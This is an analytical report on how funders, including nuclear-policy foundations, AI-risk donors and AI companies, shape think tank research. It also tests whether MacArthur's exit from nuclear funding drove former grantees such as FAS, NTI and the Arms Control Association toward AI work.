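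Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed 13 people in 2020 and 2021 to find out what effect the funding had. Nine were current or former think tank staff, and four had managed grants, two of them for governments, one for an arms company and one for a foundation.

Outright censorship was rare. One researcher said a director had canceled a whole project under pressure from its main funder. Another believed a government had deliberately bankrupted a think tank by withdrawing its money, because the staff kept questioning deterrence.

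Self-censorship was much more common. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and they more often avoided a subject than changed a conclusion. Some grant managers counted on this. One, from a foreign ministry, said the ministry influenced recipients mainly through their fear of losing the next grant. The arms company's manager hoped grantees would think twice before contradicting the company, and added, "To be honest, I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce" (Egeland and Pelopidas, *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*).

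Egeland and Pelopidas think the largest effect of funding is "perspective filtering", in which funders support people who already agree with them, so nobody has to change a conclusion. At the Quincy Institute's 2025 panel *Think Tank Funding in America*, Pelopidas accepted the common defense that think tank analysts believe what they write, but said that funders' expectations affect whom think tanks hire.

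Filtering is also the hardest effect to demonstrate. Egeland and Pelopidas didn't compare what think tanks published with who paid them, and they had no unfunded group for comparison because every think tank in the sample took the money. Many foreign policy experts might support deterrence anyway, because they used to work in government or find the arguments persuasive. Egeland and Pelopidas accept that their evidence only makes the hypothesis plausible. They still suggest that people treat think tanks with large donations from such funders as public relations operations, a much stronger conclusion than 13 interviews can support.

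Responsible Statecraft (2021), a magazine critical of US military policy, was more careful when it covered similar research. It conceded that nobody knew how the money had influenced the work, partly because few think tanks disclose who paid for a particular report.

### How think tanks defend themselves

No think tank in the sample seems to have published a reply to Egeland and Pelopidas. The Peterson Institute for International Economics made the usual defense in a 2014 letter answering a magazine's criticism of its work on trade. The institute said it was transparent, had a variety of donors, had agreements that donors can't influence its conclusions, and published its data so that others could check the results.

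The Institute for Security and Technology's *Intellectual Independence Policy* similarly states that the institute keeps control of sponsored work and accepts money only from donors who don't try to interfere. This is a reasonable protection against censorship, but it does little about filtering, because donors can choose proposals they already like and then have no need to interfere.

When an organization has many donors, no single one can close it. But the analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed disagreed about whether having many donors makes the work more independent. One thought it did, while another said that trying to please several funders reduced the argument to a banal consensus.

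### Do foundations and AI donors have the same influence?

Unlike a weapons maker, a foundation has no commercial reason to protect nuclear deterrence. Egeland and Pelopidas left donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons out of their count because they thought the sums were tiny by comparison. Yet Pelopidas's research program refuses money from disarmament advocates as well as weapons makers, evidently because he thinks a cause can also create a conflict of interest.

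Of the concerns about nuclear funders, censorship probably applies least to AI funders. FLI paid for the FAS workshops and helped organize them, yet FAS published the participants' doubts about an AI version of the nonproliferation system. FLI would presumably have preferred a more hopeful conclusion.

Self-censorship carries over better to foundations, because it comes from grantees' fear of losing the next grant, and a foundation can refuse to renew as easily as a ministry can. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, for example, publicly criticized MacArthur's nuclear bet after the foundation had announced its exit. He may have said the same to its staff years earlier, but a grantee has much less to lose by criticizing a funder that will not give it more money.

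AI donors filter work much as nuclear foundations did, and may do so more, because AI-risk money is more concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied almost three-quarters of the AI-risk money counted for 2025, while MacArthur, at its height, supplied about a third of foundation money for nuclear work. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had awarded $330 million in the field by 2023, which let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", such as training programs, conferences and new organizations.

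They also describe an argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant sped up the development of dangerous AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over OpenAI's approach to safety.

Politico made a broader charge in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. An organization funded by Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico suggested that their focus on catastrophe could push aside other worries about AI and benefit companies with ties to the network. The salaries are a fact, but the effect on policy is only a possibility and would be very hard to measure. Nuclear funders have also paid for fellowships in Washington for decades, with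 few objections.

### Subjects, results, time and eligibility

At the Quincy panel, Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy, argued that how funders give money matters more for independence than who gives it. She was presenting a survey with 297 usable responses from 95 countries. At most one in eight recipients answered, and the survey measured only what think tank staff believe about their independence. Still, her argument fits the nuclear field, where grant terms vary more than funders' opinions.

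Funders can shape work by choosing its subject. One of the analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed said that whoever controls the questions doesn't need to provide the answers. A call for proposals gives funders that control without putting pressure on anyone. The Arms Control Association was free to reach any conclusion about AI and nuclear operations, but Carnegie Corporation had chosen new technology as the subject. The Consortium's call steered applicants less because it offered five subjects.

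The Consortium's second call asked applicants what access they already had to the people they meant to influence (Carnegie Corporation of New York). A group that officials refuse to meet, perhaps because it opposes their policy, will struggle to show that it has any.

Campos and Schiff point out that nobody can observe whether an AI-risk grant prevented a catastrophe, so funders rely on indirect signs of progress, which they choose according to their own views about where AI is heading. A grantee who disagrees with those views may do good work and still look unsuccessful. Nuclear funders can't observe prevented wars either, but they can at least count warheads and treaties.

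Short grants give funders more say, because grantees soon have to ask for money again and will be careful not to displease the funder in the last year. MacArthur's final grants ran for up to three years with no prospect of renewal, so the foundation probably had the least say over its grantees' work as it was leaving the field. Grantees called this long, flexible support "invaluable", according to the foundation's evaluation.

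Foundations usually ask applicants who else supports them. Michael Hartmann, who spent almost 20 years at the Bradley Foundation, a conservative grantmaker in Milwaukee, told a panel that he and his colleagues used the answers partly for reassurance, because they worried less about recommending a grant if another foundation was already paying. This is sensible for the funder, but it makes the first grant the hardest to get. It also means that grantees lost a reference as well as money when MacArthur left nuclear funding.

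### What a $500,000 grant leaves

Limits on overhead also affect the work, because they determine which organizations can afford to accept a grant. In the Consortium's first call, Carnegie Corporation and PAX sapiens allowed up to 15 percent for indirect costs and Longview 10 percent, with some exceptions. Founders Pledge had no fixed limit but preferred lower rates (Carnegie Corporation of New York). The second call set a general maximum of 15 percent.

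If an organization wins a $500,000 grant that limits overhead to 15 percent of the project's direct costs, it can spend about $435,000 on direct costs and $65,000 on overhead. If its real overhead is 30 percent, it needs about $130,000 and must find the other $65,000 itself. The table shows the same grant at Longview's rate and at MacArthur's, which has been 29 percent since 2020.

| Overhead limit | Direct costs | Overhead the funder pays | Real overhead at 30% | Gap |
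|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $455,000 | $45,000 | $136,000 | $91,000 |
| 15% | $435,000 | $65,000 | $130,000 | $65,000 |
| 29% | $388,000 | $112,000 | $116,000 | $4,000 |

If all 12 winners of the Consortium's first round had real overhead of 30 percent but received only 15 percent for it, they would have been about $710,000 short in total on $5.44 million of grants. Winning several such grants can put an organization in financial trouble.

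MacArthur used to pay 15 percent as well, according to its *Indirect Cost Policy FAQs*. It changed the rate after working with four other foundations on the problem, and admitted in *Changing How We Support Indirect Costs* that its old policy "fell short" of what projects cost to run. The new rate comes from a study of tax filings by more than 130,000 American nonprofits, in which 29 percent was the lowest rate associated with financially healthy organizations. Most of those nonprofits aren't think tanks, so the right figure for a nuclear policy group could be higher or lower.

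The gap also depends on what counts as a direct cost. The MacArthur Foundation's *Indirect Cost Policy* lets grantees charge the project for its share of rent and utilities before adding the 29 percent. An applicant to the Consortium who could do the same would have a smaller gap than the table suggests. Funders with low limits can also fairly say that more of their money goes to the work itself. On a $500,000 grant, the 15 percent limit leaves $47,000 more for the project than MacArthur's rate does.

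General operating support avoids the problem because the recipient can use it to cover the gap. The average Preserve grant was about $430,000 a year over three years, and one year's money would cover the shortfall on six grants like the one in the example. Organizations that lost MacArthur's flexible money therefore also became less able to accept project grants from other funders.

### When AI companies pay

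AI companies fund some of the organizations that advise governments about AI, including several that work on nuclear weapons. In 2023, Google's charitable arm started a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities (Gosselink, 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*). According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the first recipients included the Carnegie Endowment, CSIS, the Center for a New American Security and IST. Johnson (2026) announced another $15 million in *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*, and CSIS was again among the recipients.

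Google chose three themes for the new round. One covers "the infrastructure and energy demands required to power AI leadership" and how these advances can make countries more competitive. A researcher can criticize Google under that heading, but its wording implies that somebody should build the infrastructure. Another theme, security and governance, leaves more room for criticism. By choosing the themes, Google filters research in the way Egeland and Pelopidas described, and it has a commercial interest in the findings.

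In August 2026, NTI won a grant from OpenAI's call for research on AI's effects on the economy and society, along with the American Enterprise Institute and the Tax Foundation (Chalfant 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). OpenAI chose 14 organizations from more than 400 applications. NTI's grant is for an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*.

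The project is useful, and OpenAI has good reasons to want it. But if NTI received a warning about OpenAI's own models, it would have to circulate bad news about its donor. NTI could reduce this conflict by letting other organizations decide which warnings to pass on. The grant concerns biology, so it doesn't replace nuclear money.

IST's 2025 donors included Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as Coefficient Giving, Longview and the German foreign office (Institute for Security and Technology). IST names 27 donors, leaves others anonymous and gives no amounts. That year, it ran a task force on protecting the most advanced AI models from theft by foreign governments. The task force drafted a standard with 43 security controls, with help from engineers at AI companies.

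IST credits Coefficient with supporting the task force, so the technology companies may have paid for something else, such as its cybersecurity work. The standard isn't obviously lenient toward them, because it aims at a level of security that no AI company has reached. But without amounts or a list of which donor paid for which project, an outsider can't tell how much IST depends on the companies. Egeland and Pelopidas recommend that think tanks publish every donor and sum, but for company money it matters just as much which project was funded.

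Conflicts are sharpest for groups that test AI companies' models. METR, one such group, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, which would exclude gifts from Anthropic's founders. But it does use "significant free tokens" (free use of AI models) for its tests and research. Testers need access to the models, so a company that can withdraw that access has influence even if it gives no money.

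IAPS, the think tank that runs paid fellowships in AI policy, refuses all money from for-profit organizations. It accepts donations from individuals, and its published rule doesn't mention people who got rich from AI companies. The rule also doesn't make clear whether IAPS would accept money from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose wealth depends on OpenAI's value. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and that they acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest.

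Another approach is to put an intermediary between the companies and the grantees. The AI Safety Fund has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and some philanthropies, and the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed it at first (Frontier Model Forum). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund for testing their models, and that the Frontier Model Forum help start it. Pooling would stop one company from punishing a tester for a bad result, but the companies would still share an interest in tests they can pass. A levy that governments collect and distribute would come closer to removing that interest, though Egeland and Pelopidas would point out that governments have interests too.

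### The case for outside money

Some people in the nuclear field would welcome more influence from outsiders. Like MacArthur's evaluators, Ploughshares considers the field hard to enter, and it writes that this discourages creative thinkers. If insiders have repeated the same ideas for years, a funder with different questions could improve the work, even if the funder picks the subjects.

The history of research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, supports this view. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical work showing that NATO administrators in the 1980s agreed to stall funding for nuclear winter studies and dropped the subject from their list of those worth sponsoring. FLI, a donor from outside the nuclear establishment with less reason to avoid the subject, chose to fund research on it in 2022.

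Funders within the field have also paid for uncomfortable questions. One of the analysts interviewed in 2020 and 2021 said there was no money for questioning deterrence. MacArthur's Innovate grants then funded that work and brought more varied people into the debate.

New funding has also supported new subjects more than newcomers to the field. The Consortium's first call didn't require experience in nuclear policy, and Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organization, won a grant, but most of the other winners were established universities and security think tanks. FAS also used its grant from FLI mainly to bring in experienced security experts.

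## Did the loss of nuclear money cause the turn to AI?

If the loss of nuclear money caused nonproliferation organizations to turn to AI, fewer of them would have started AI programs, or they would have started later, had MacArthur kept funding nuclear work. A group that lost a MacArthur grant and then won an AI grant doesn't prove this, because it might have taken the AI money anyway.

The evidence is mostly against the claim that the loss of nuclear money caused the turn to AI. Among former MacArthur grantees with usable figures, the groups that depended least on the foundation tended to move to AI first, and the group that depended on it most seems not to have moved at all. But this comparison covers only a handful of organizations, and the lost money probably did matter to at least one of them, the Arms Control Association.

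### What each explanation predicts

There are at least four other explanations, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Groups lost MacArthur's money | The groups that depended most on MacArthur moved first and furthest, after 2021 |
| AI money attracted them | Well-funded groups moved too, often into AI subjects unrelated to nuclear weapons |
| AI became important to nuclear risk | Nuclear funders paid for the work, and it stayed close to nuclear weapons |
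| Governments wanted the work | Agencies paid for it or asked for it |
| Groups had broad founding missions | Groups that already covered several technologies moved, and single-issue groups didn't |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A group that has just lost a quarter of its income has more reason to accept AI money, so MacArthur's exit could have made that money more tempting. If so, groups with small reserves should have moved furthest toward AI.

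The dates of new AI programs do little to show whether the loss of nuclear money caused them. MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that its funding would end, but its last large grants ran out between about 2023 and early 2025, so a group could have felt the loss at any time in those four years. AI-risk funding was growing quickly over the same period, so an AI program that began in 2024 or 2025 fits the loss of MacArthur's money and the draw of AI money equally well. Comparing groups by how much they depended on MacArthur is a better test, because dependence varied between groups while the growth in AI money was much the same for all of them.

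When MacArthur left, Toma expected the opposite effect, with less money for emerging technologies. In the same paper, from June 2022, she suggested that new funders study how military AI affects nuclear command and control. ChatGPT was released five months later, so people in the nuclear field were already interested in the subject before the AI boom.

### Seven former grantees

The table below compares seven organizations that received MacArthur money. Where possible, MacArthur's share is the yearly value of its grants divided by the organization's average revenue over roughly the four years before the exit. A single year's revenue would be misleading because nonprofits usually report a multi-year grant as revenue all at once. For example, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's revenue fell from $1.7 million in 2019 to $0.5 million in 2020 while its spending hardly changed,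 according to ProPublica's compilation of its tax filings, *Center For Arms Control And Non Proliferation*.

| Organization | MacArthur's share of revenue before 2021 | First known AI program or project | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | about 29% | none found | – |
| Arms Control Association | about 26% | October 2025, one project | Carnegie Corporation |
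| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | about 17% | October 2025, a series of articles | Future of Life Institute |
| Federation of American Scientists (FAS) | about 15% | June 2024 | Carnegie Corporation, then Future of Life Institute |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | probably under 13% | 2025, FutureSafe | unknown |
| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | none recorded, 2020–2024 | 2023 | US State Department |
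| Carnegie Endowment | unknown | 2023 or earlier | Google |

The figure for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation excludes the $1.1 million the Center made from selling assets in 2017, and is based on the assumption that MacArthur's $335,000 a year was typical.

The figure for MacArthur's share of NTI's funding is an upper limit. Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* ranks MacArthur fourth among NTI's institutional donors for 2019 to 2025, behind the Peterson Foundation, which gave $8.95 million. MacArthur therefore gave less than $8.95 million of the $68.7 million in recorded grants. Its share of NTI's total revenue is probably much lower, since NTI also raises money directly from individuals. In 2012 MacArthur gave NTI $1 million over two years, around 3 percent of the annual budget that GiveWell reported.

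IST barely counts as a former grantee, since the only MacArthur money it is known to have benefited from paid for the 2019 workshop on nuclear command systems. It is a useful comparison because it had almost no MacArthur funding to lose when the foundation left.

If the loss of money caused the turn, the more dependent group in any pair should usually have moved earlier. Six groups have a known level of dependence, or a known limit on it, which gives 15 pairs. In 11 of them, the more dependent group moved later or not at all. In one, the more dependent group moved earlier, with FAS moving before NTI. The order in the other three is unclear because the Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin* and NTI all moved in 2025. If dependence had nothing to do with timing, chance would produce a result this lopsided between 1 and 14 percent of the time, depending on the order within those three pairs.

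Size probably explains the order in which groups turned to AI better than dependence on MacArthur does, so the order doesn't show that MacArthur's money kept its grantees away from AI. The most dependent groups were also small, and large organizations have more fundraisers, contacts and staff to put on a new subject. IST is an exception, since it is not much bigger than the Arms Control Association, but its original name was Technology for Global Security. Still, the order is some evidence against the view that lost money drove the change.

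The size of the AI work relative to each organization's budget gives the claim more support. The Arms Control Association's AI project, including its partners' share, is worth about 17 percent of the association's latest annual revenue. FutureSafe accounts for 4 percent of NTI's spending, and the Future of Life Institute's grant was worth about 3 percent of FAS's revenue. By this measure, the association, the most dependent of the three on MacArthur, moved furthest toward AI. However, any $500,000 grant would be a large share of revenue for an organization that small.

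### FAS and NTI

FAS had become much less dependent on the MacArthur Foundation before the foundation left. In 2017 MacArthur gave it $1.87 million for general operations over three years and seven months, or about $520,000 a year. The annual amount equaled 35 percent of FAS's revenue in the year to June 2018 but only 14 percent three years later, because other income had grown. In the year to June 2022, revenue rose from $3.6 million to $28.9 million, according to ProPublica. Grantable lists the Walton Family Foundation ($18.4 million) and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation ($4.8 million) as FAS's largest donors from 2020 to 2024, and neither is known for nuclear work. FAS as a whole was not short of money when it received $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute in September 2024.

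The loss of nuclear money may have affected the nuclear staff at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), because donors who pay for other subjects don't usually let an organization spend their money on counting warheads. MacArthur's last two grants to FAS were $300,000 for 21 months of general operations and $125,000 for a pilot fellowship, both much smaller than the one from 2017.

Carnegie Corporation probably made up the difference. Carnegie Corporation of New York lists $2 million for FAS in 2024, compared with $176,000 in 2022. If the $2 million is the three-year grant for studying nuclear command and AI, it is worth about $670,000 a year, more than MacArthur's general support. FAS would then have replaced its nuclear money with more nuclear money, except that the new grant was partly for work on AI. (The $2 million would also raise the known total for work on AI's effect on nuclear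 weapons from about $3.8 million to $5.8 million, still only about 1 percent of what AI-risk funders gave in 2025.)

This suggests a weaker claim, that MacArthur's exit left groups more dependent on Carnegie Corporation just as Carnegie was becoming interested in AI. That is plausible for FAS and the Arms Control Association. But Carnegie was funding work on emerging technologies before MacArthur left, and it might have made the same offers if MacArthur had stayed.

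The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an even clearer case of a well-funded group that moved into a new subject, and losing one foundation was unlikely to have pushed it there. FutureSafe cost $851,168 in 2025 out of total spending of $23.2 million, according to NTI's *Meeting the Moment* (2026), and NTI's two main nuclear programs together cost eight times as much as FutureSafe. Individuals supplied 47 percent of NTI's revenue, foundations 31 percent and companies 19 percent. NTI also had other large foundation donors before MacArthur left, such as the Peterson Foundation, which gave it $5 million in 2019.

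NTI's interest in AI is harder to date. NTI credits its former leaders, Ernest Moniz and Joan Rohlfing, with expanding its mission to cover emerging technologies and AI "over the past eight years". Moniz arrived in 2017, so the expansion may have begun before MacArthur left, but NTI gives no date for the AI part. Its biology program also works on AI, and that work may be older than FutureSafe. If so, NTI moved earlier than the table shows, which would slightly strengthen the case against the loss of nuclear money as the cause.

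Coefficient Giving, the largest AI-risk funder, was among NTI's donors in 2025. NTI doesn't say what the money was for, and it may have gone to biosecurity.

### The Arms Control Association and the *Bulletin*

The Arms Control Association best fits the explanation that the loss of nuclear money caused the turn to AI. MacArthur reduced its support gradually. MacArthur Foundation's *Arms Control Association* lists general operating grants of $1.2 million over three years from 2018, $400,000 for one year from 2021 and $650,000 for two years from 2022. The association then ran deficits of $228,000 in the year to June 2024 and $199,000 in the next, according to ProPublica's *Arms Control Association*. Its net assets had fallen to $1.3 million, enough for about nine months of spending. Part of each deficit may be an accounting effect, because the association probably reported MacArthur's last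 grant as revenue before spending it. Even so, its finances gave it good reason to apply when Carnegie Corporation asked for proposals on technology in early 2025.

The association also had some flexible money from other donors. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2024 Grants* lists $75,000 in general support for it. In June 2025, a few months before it announced the AI project, Carnegie Corporation gave it two years of general support (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Arms Control Association*). The association had probably applied for the AI project by then, but its staff could still have dropped the idea once the general support arrived. They didn't, so they may simply have thought AI in nuclear operations was worth studying.

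The *Bulletin* is a harder case. MacArthur gave it $700,000 for two years in 2019 and $1.5 million for three years and three months in 2021 (MacArthur Foundation's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The yearly amount rose by about a third, from $350,000 to $460,000, as the foundation was leaving. It lost this funding in late 2024 or early 2025, and MacArthur's only later grant was $5,000 for the *Bulletin*'s annual dinner. ProPublica's *Bulletin Of The Atomic Scientists* records a deficit of $639,000 in the year to June 2024, though part of it may again be an accounting effect. The AI series paid for by the Future of Life Institute began in October 2025, so the order of events fits the explanation that the loss of nuclear money caused the turn to AI.

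The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had been moving toward AI for years. In 2019, MacArthur described the *Bulletin*'s subjects as nuclear weapons, climate change and emerging technologies in the life sciences. By 2021, the phrase "in the life sciences" was gone. In January 2022, while MacArthur was still giving it more money than before, the *Bulletin* listed "disruptive technologies" as one of its three main areas (Yue 2022). Its 2025 annual report names AI as one of these technologies. The new money may have led the *Bulletin* to publish more articles about AI, but AI already fell within its mission.

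### The group that stayed nuclear

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost the largest known share of its income of any group in the table, but it doesn't appear to have started an AI program. In November 2026, its website listed about ten policy topics, and AI wasn't one of them. The center may still mention AI in briefings or have applied for AI grants without success.

The center could afford to stay as it was, and Tierney was right to call it "very stable" in 2024. He didn't mention in his appeal that the center had net assets of $5.2 million at the end of 2020, more than five times what it spent that year, though some of that money may have been restricted. Revenue then recovered to about $1.5 million a year in 2022 and 2023, a third above its average before MacArthur left, and the center ended 2023 with more in reserve than it had at MacArthur's exit. Its investments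 earned $161,000 in 2023, nearly half of MacArthur's old annual grant.

Other donors evidently replaced the money, perhaps partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made people worry about nuclear war again. Carnegie Corporation gave the center grants in March, September and December 2022. Its stated reason for the September grant was that the war had increased demand from Congress and the media for information about nuclear weapons.

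The center lost nuclear money and did not turn to AI, so the loss does not always lead to AI work. Its case is still consistent with the narrower idea that the loss pushes groups with small reserves toward AI. The Arms Control Association had enough in reserve to cover nine months of spending and took on an AI project, while the center had enough for about five years and did not. Two organizations are too few to establish a rule, and the center's work, which is mostly briefing Congress, may simply have suited AI funders less.

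The next two years should provide a better test. Carnegie Corporation's December 2024 grant to the center, which it described as "a final grant", lasts 24 months (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*). By early 2027 the center will have lost both of the field's largest traditional funders. If it starts an AI program soon afterward, that would be some evidence that the loss of nuclear money caused the turn to AI, and much stronger evidence if its reserves were shrinking.

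### Government demand and the subject itself

Of the seven groups, only IST is known to have started AI work with government money. NTI refuses money from the US government and received 3 percent of its 2025 revenue from other governments. Officials can also create demand for AI work without funding it. In 2025, for example, NTI started a government relations program to brief members of Congress on subjects including AI's effect on biology. But the effect of demand from officials is hard to distinguish from the more basic explanation that officials and think tanks both noticed AI had become important.

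The sources of funding for the first AI projects are more informative. Carnegie Corporation or the State Department's arms control bureau paid for those at FAS, the Arms Control Association and IST. All three projects were about nuclear weapons, as we would expect if the organizations took up AI because it matters to nuclear risk. AI-risk funders paid for the first project only at the *Bulletin* and, going by known grants, at the Carnegie Endowment. Elsewhere their money came later, and IST and FAS used it for work further from nuclear weapons. The simplest account is that nuclear specialists and their own funders became interested in AI because it might affect nuclear weapons, and AI-risk funders then paid some of them to go further into AI. Both could have happened even if MacArthur had stayed in the nuclear field.

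FAS had also worked on subjects other than nuclear weapons before. The MacArthur Foundation's record of its grants to FAS lists money for monitoring arms sales, for hearings on the space program and, in 2009, for planning a research center on digital technologies. Given that history, FAS would probably have taken up AI regardless of who funded its nuclear work.

### What the leaders say

Leaders of these organizations have discussed the lost money and AI, but rarely together. Inside Philanthropy interviewed Tierney, Kimball of the Arms Control Association, Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin* and Emma Belcher of Ploughshares about MacArthur's exit, and none mentioned AI in their published remarks. Asked for reasons to be hopeful, Bronson pointed to growing interest among readers under 35. Belcher said Ploughshares would offer flexible grants and connect nuclear work with other social justice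 causes. The Arms Control Association warned in 2021 that the exit would complicate its work on nuclear threats and the training of new specialists, but didn't predict a move to other subjects.

Leaders give reasons unrelated to money for their AI work. Christine Wormuth, who became NTI's chief executive in November 2025, introduced its work that year by citing the fast pace of technological change, a three-way arms race and growing biological risks. Joan Rohlfing is the closest thing to a personal link between the loss of nuclear money and the turn to AI. She criticized MacArthur's exit and later left NTI to start her AI company, but NTI didn't connect the two when it described her departure.

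This silence isn't strong evidence against a connection. Inside Philanthropy was writing about MacArthur, and nothing suggests that it asked about AI. Directors also have reason not to volunteer the link, since AI funders want grantees who care about the subject. A director who admitted to taking up AI because the nuclear money had run out would probably find the next grant harder to get. No leader seems to have publicly denied a connection either. Persbo and Seyle come closest to making the general argument, but they were writing about the earlier turn to government money.

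### How much can seven organizations settle?

The comparison is evidence against the claim that the loss of nuclear money was the main cause of the turn to AI across the field. If it had been, it would be odd to find large AI programs at NTI and FAS and an early one at IST. The comparison can't rule out a moderate effect on smaller groups, and the Arms Control Association seems to have been affected in this way.

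The table also covers only seven of the 94 organizations MacArthur funded under its nuclear bet and the Capstone, chosen mainly because enough is known about them. It omits groups that closed or shrank too much to apply for anything, and university centers such as Harvard's Managing the Atom, whose budgets are part of a much larger institution's. One wrong date could also change the order. For example, if the Arms Control Association had an AI project in 2022, it would have turned to AI before every other group in the table with a known share.

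A researcher could test this properly using MacArthur's published grants and nonprofits' public tax filings. For most of the 94, the researcher could work out how much each depended on the foundation, how long its reserves would last, when its last MacArthur grant ended and when it first received money for AI. The most useful comparison would be with similar organizations that never had a MacArthur grant. If they turned to AI at the same rate, MacArthur's exit probably made little difference.
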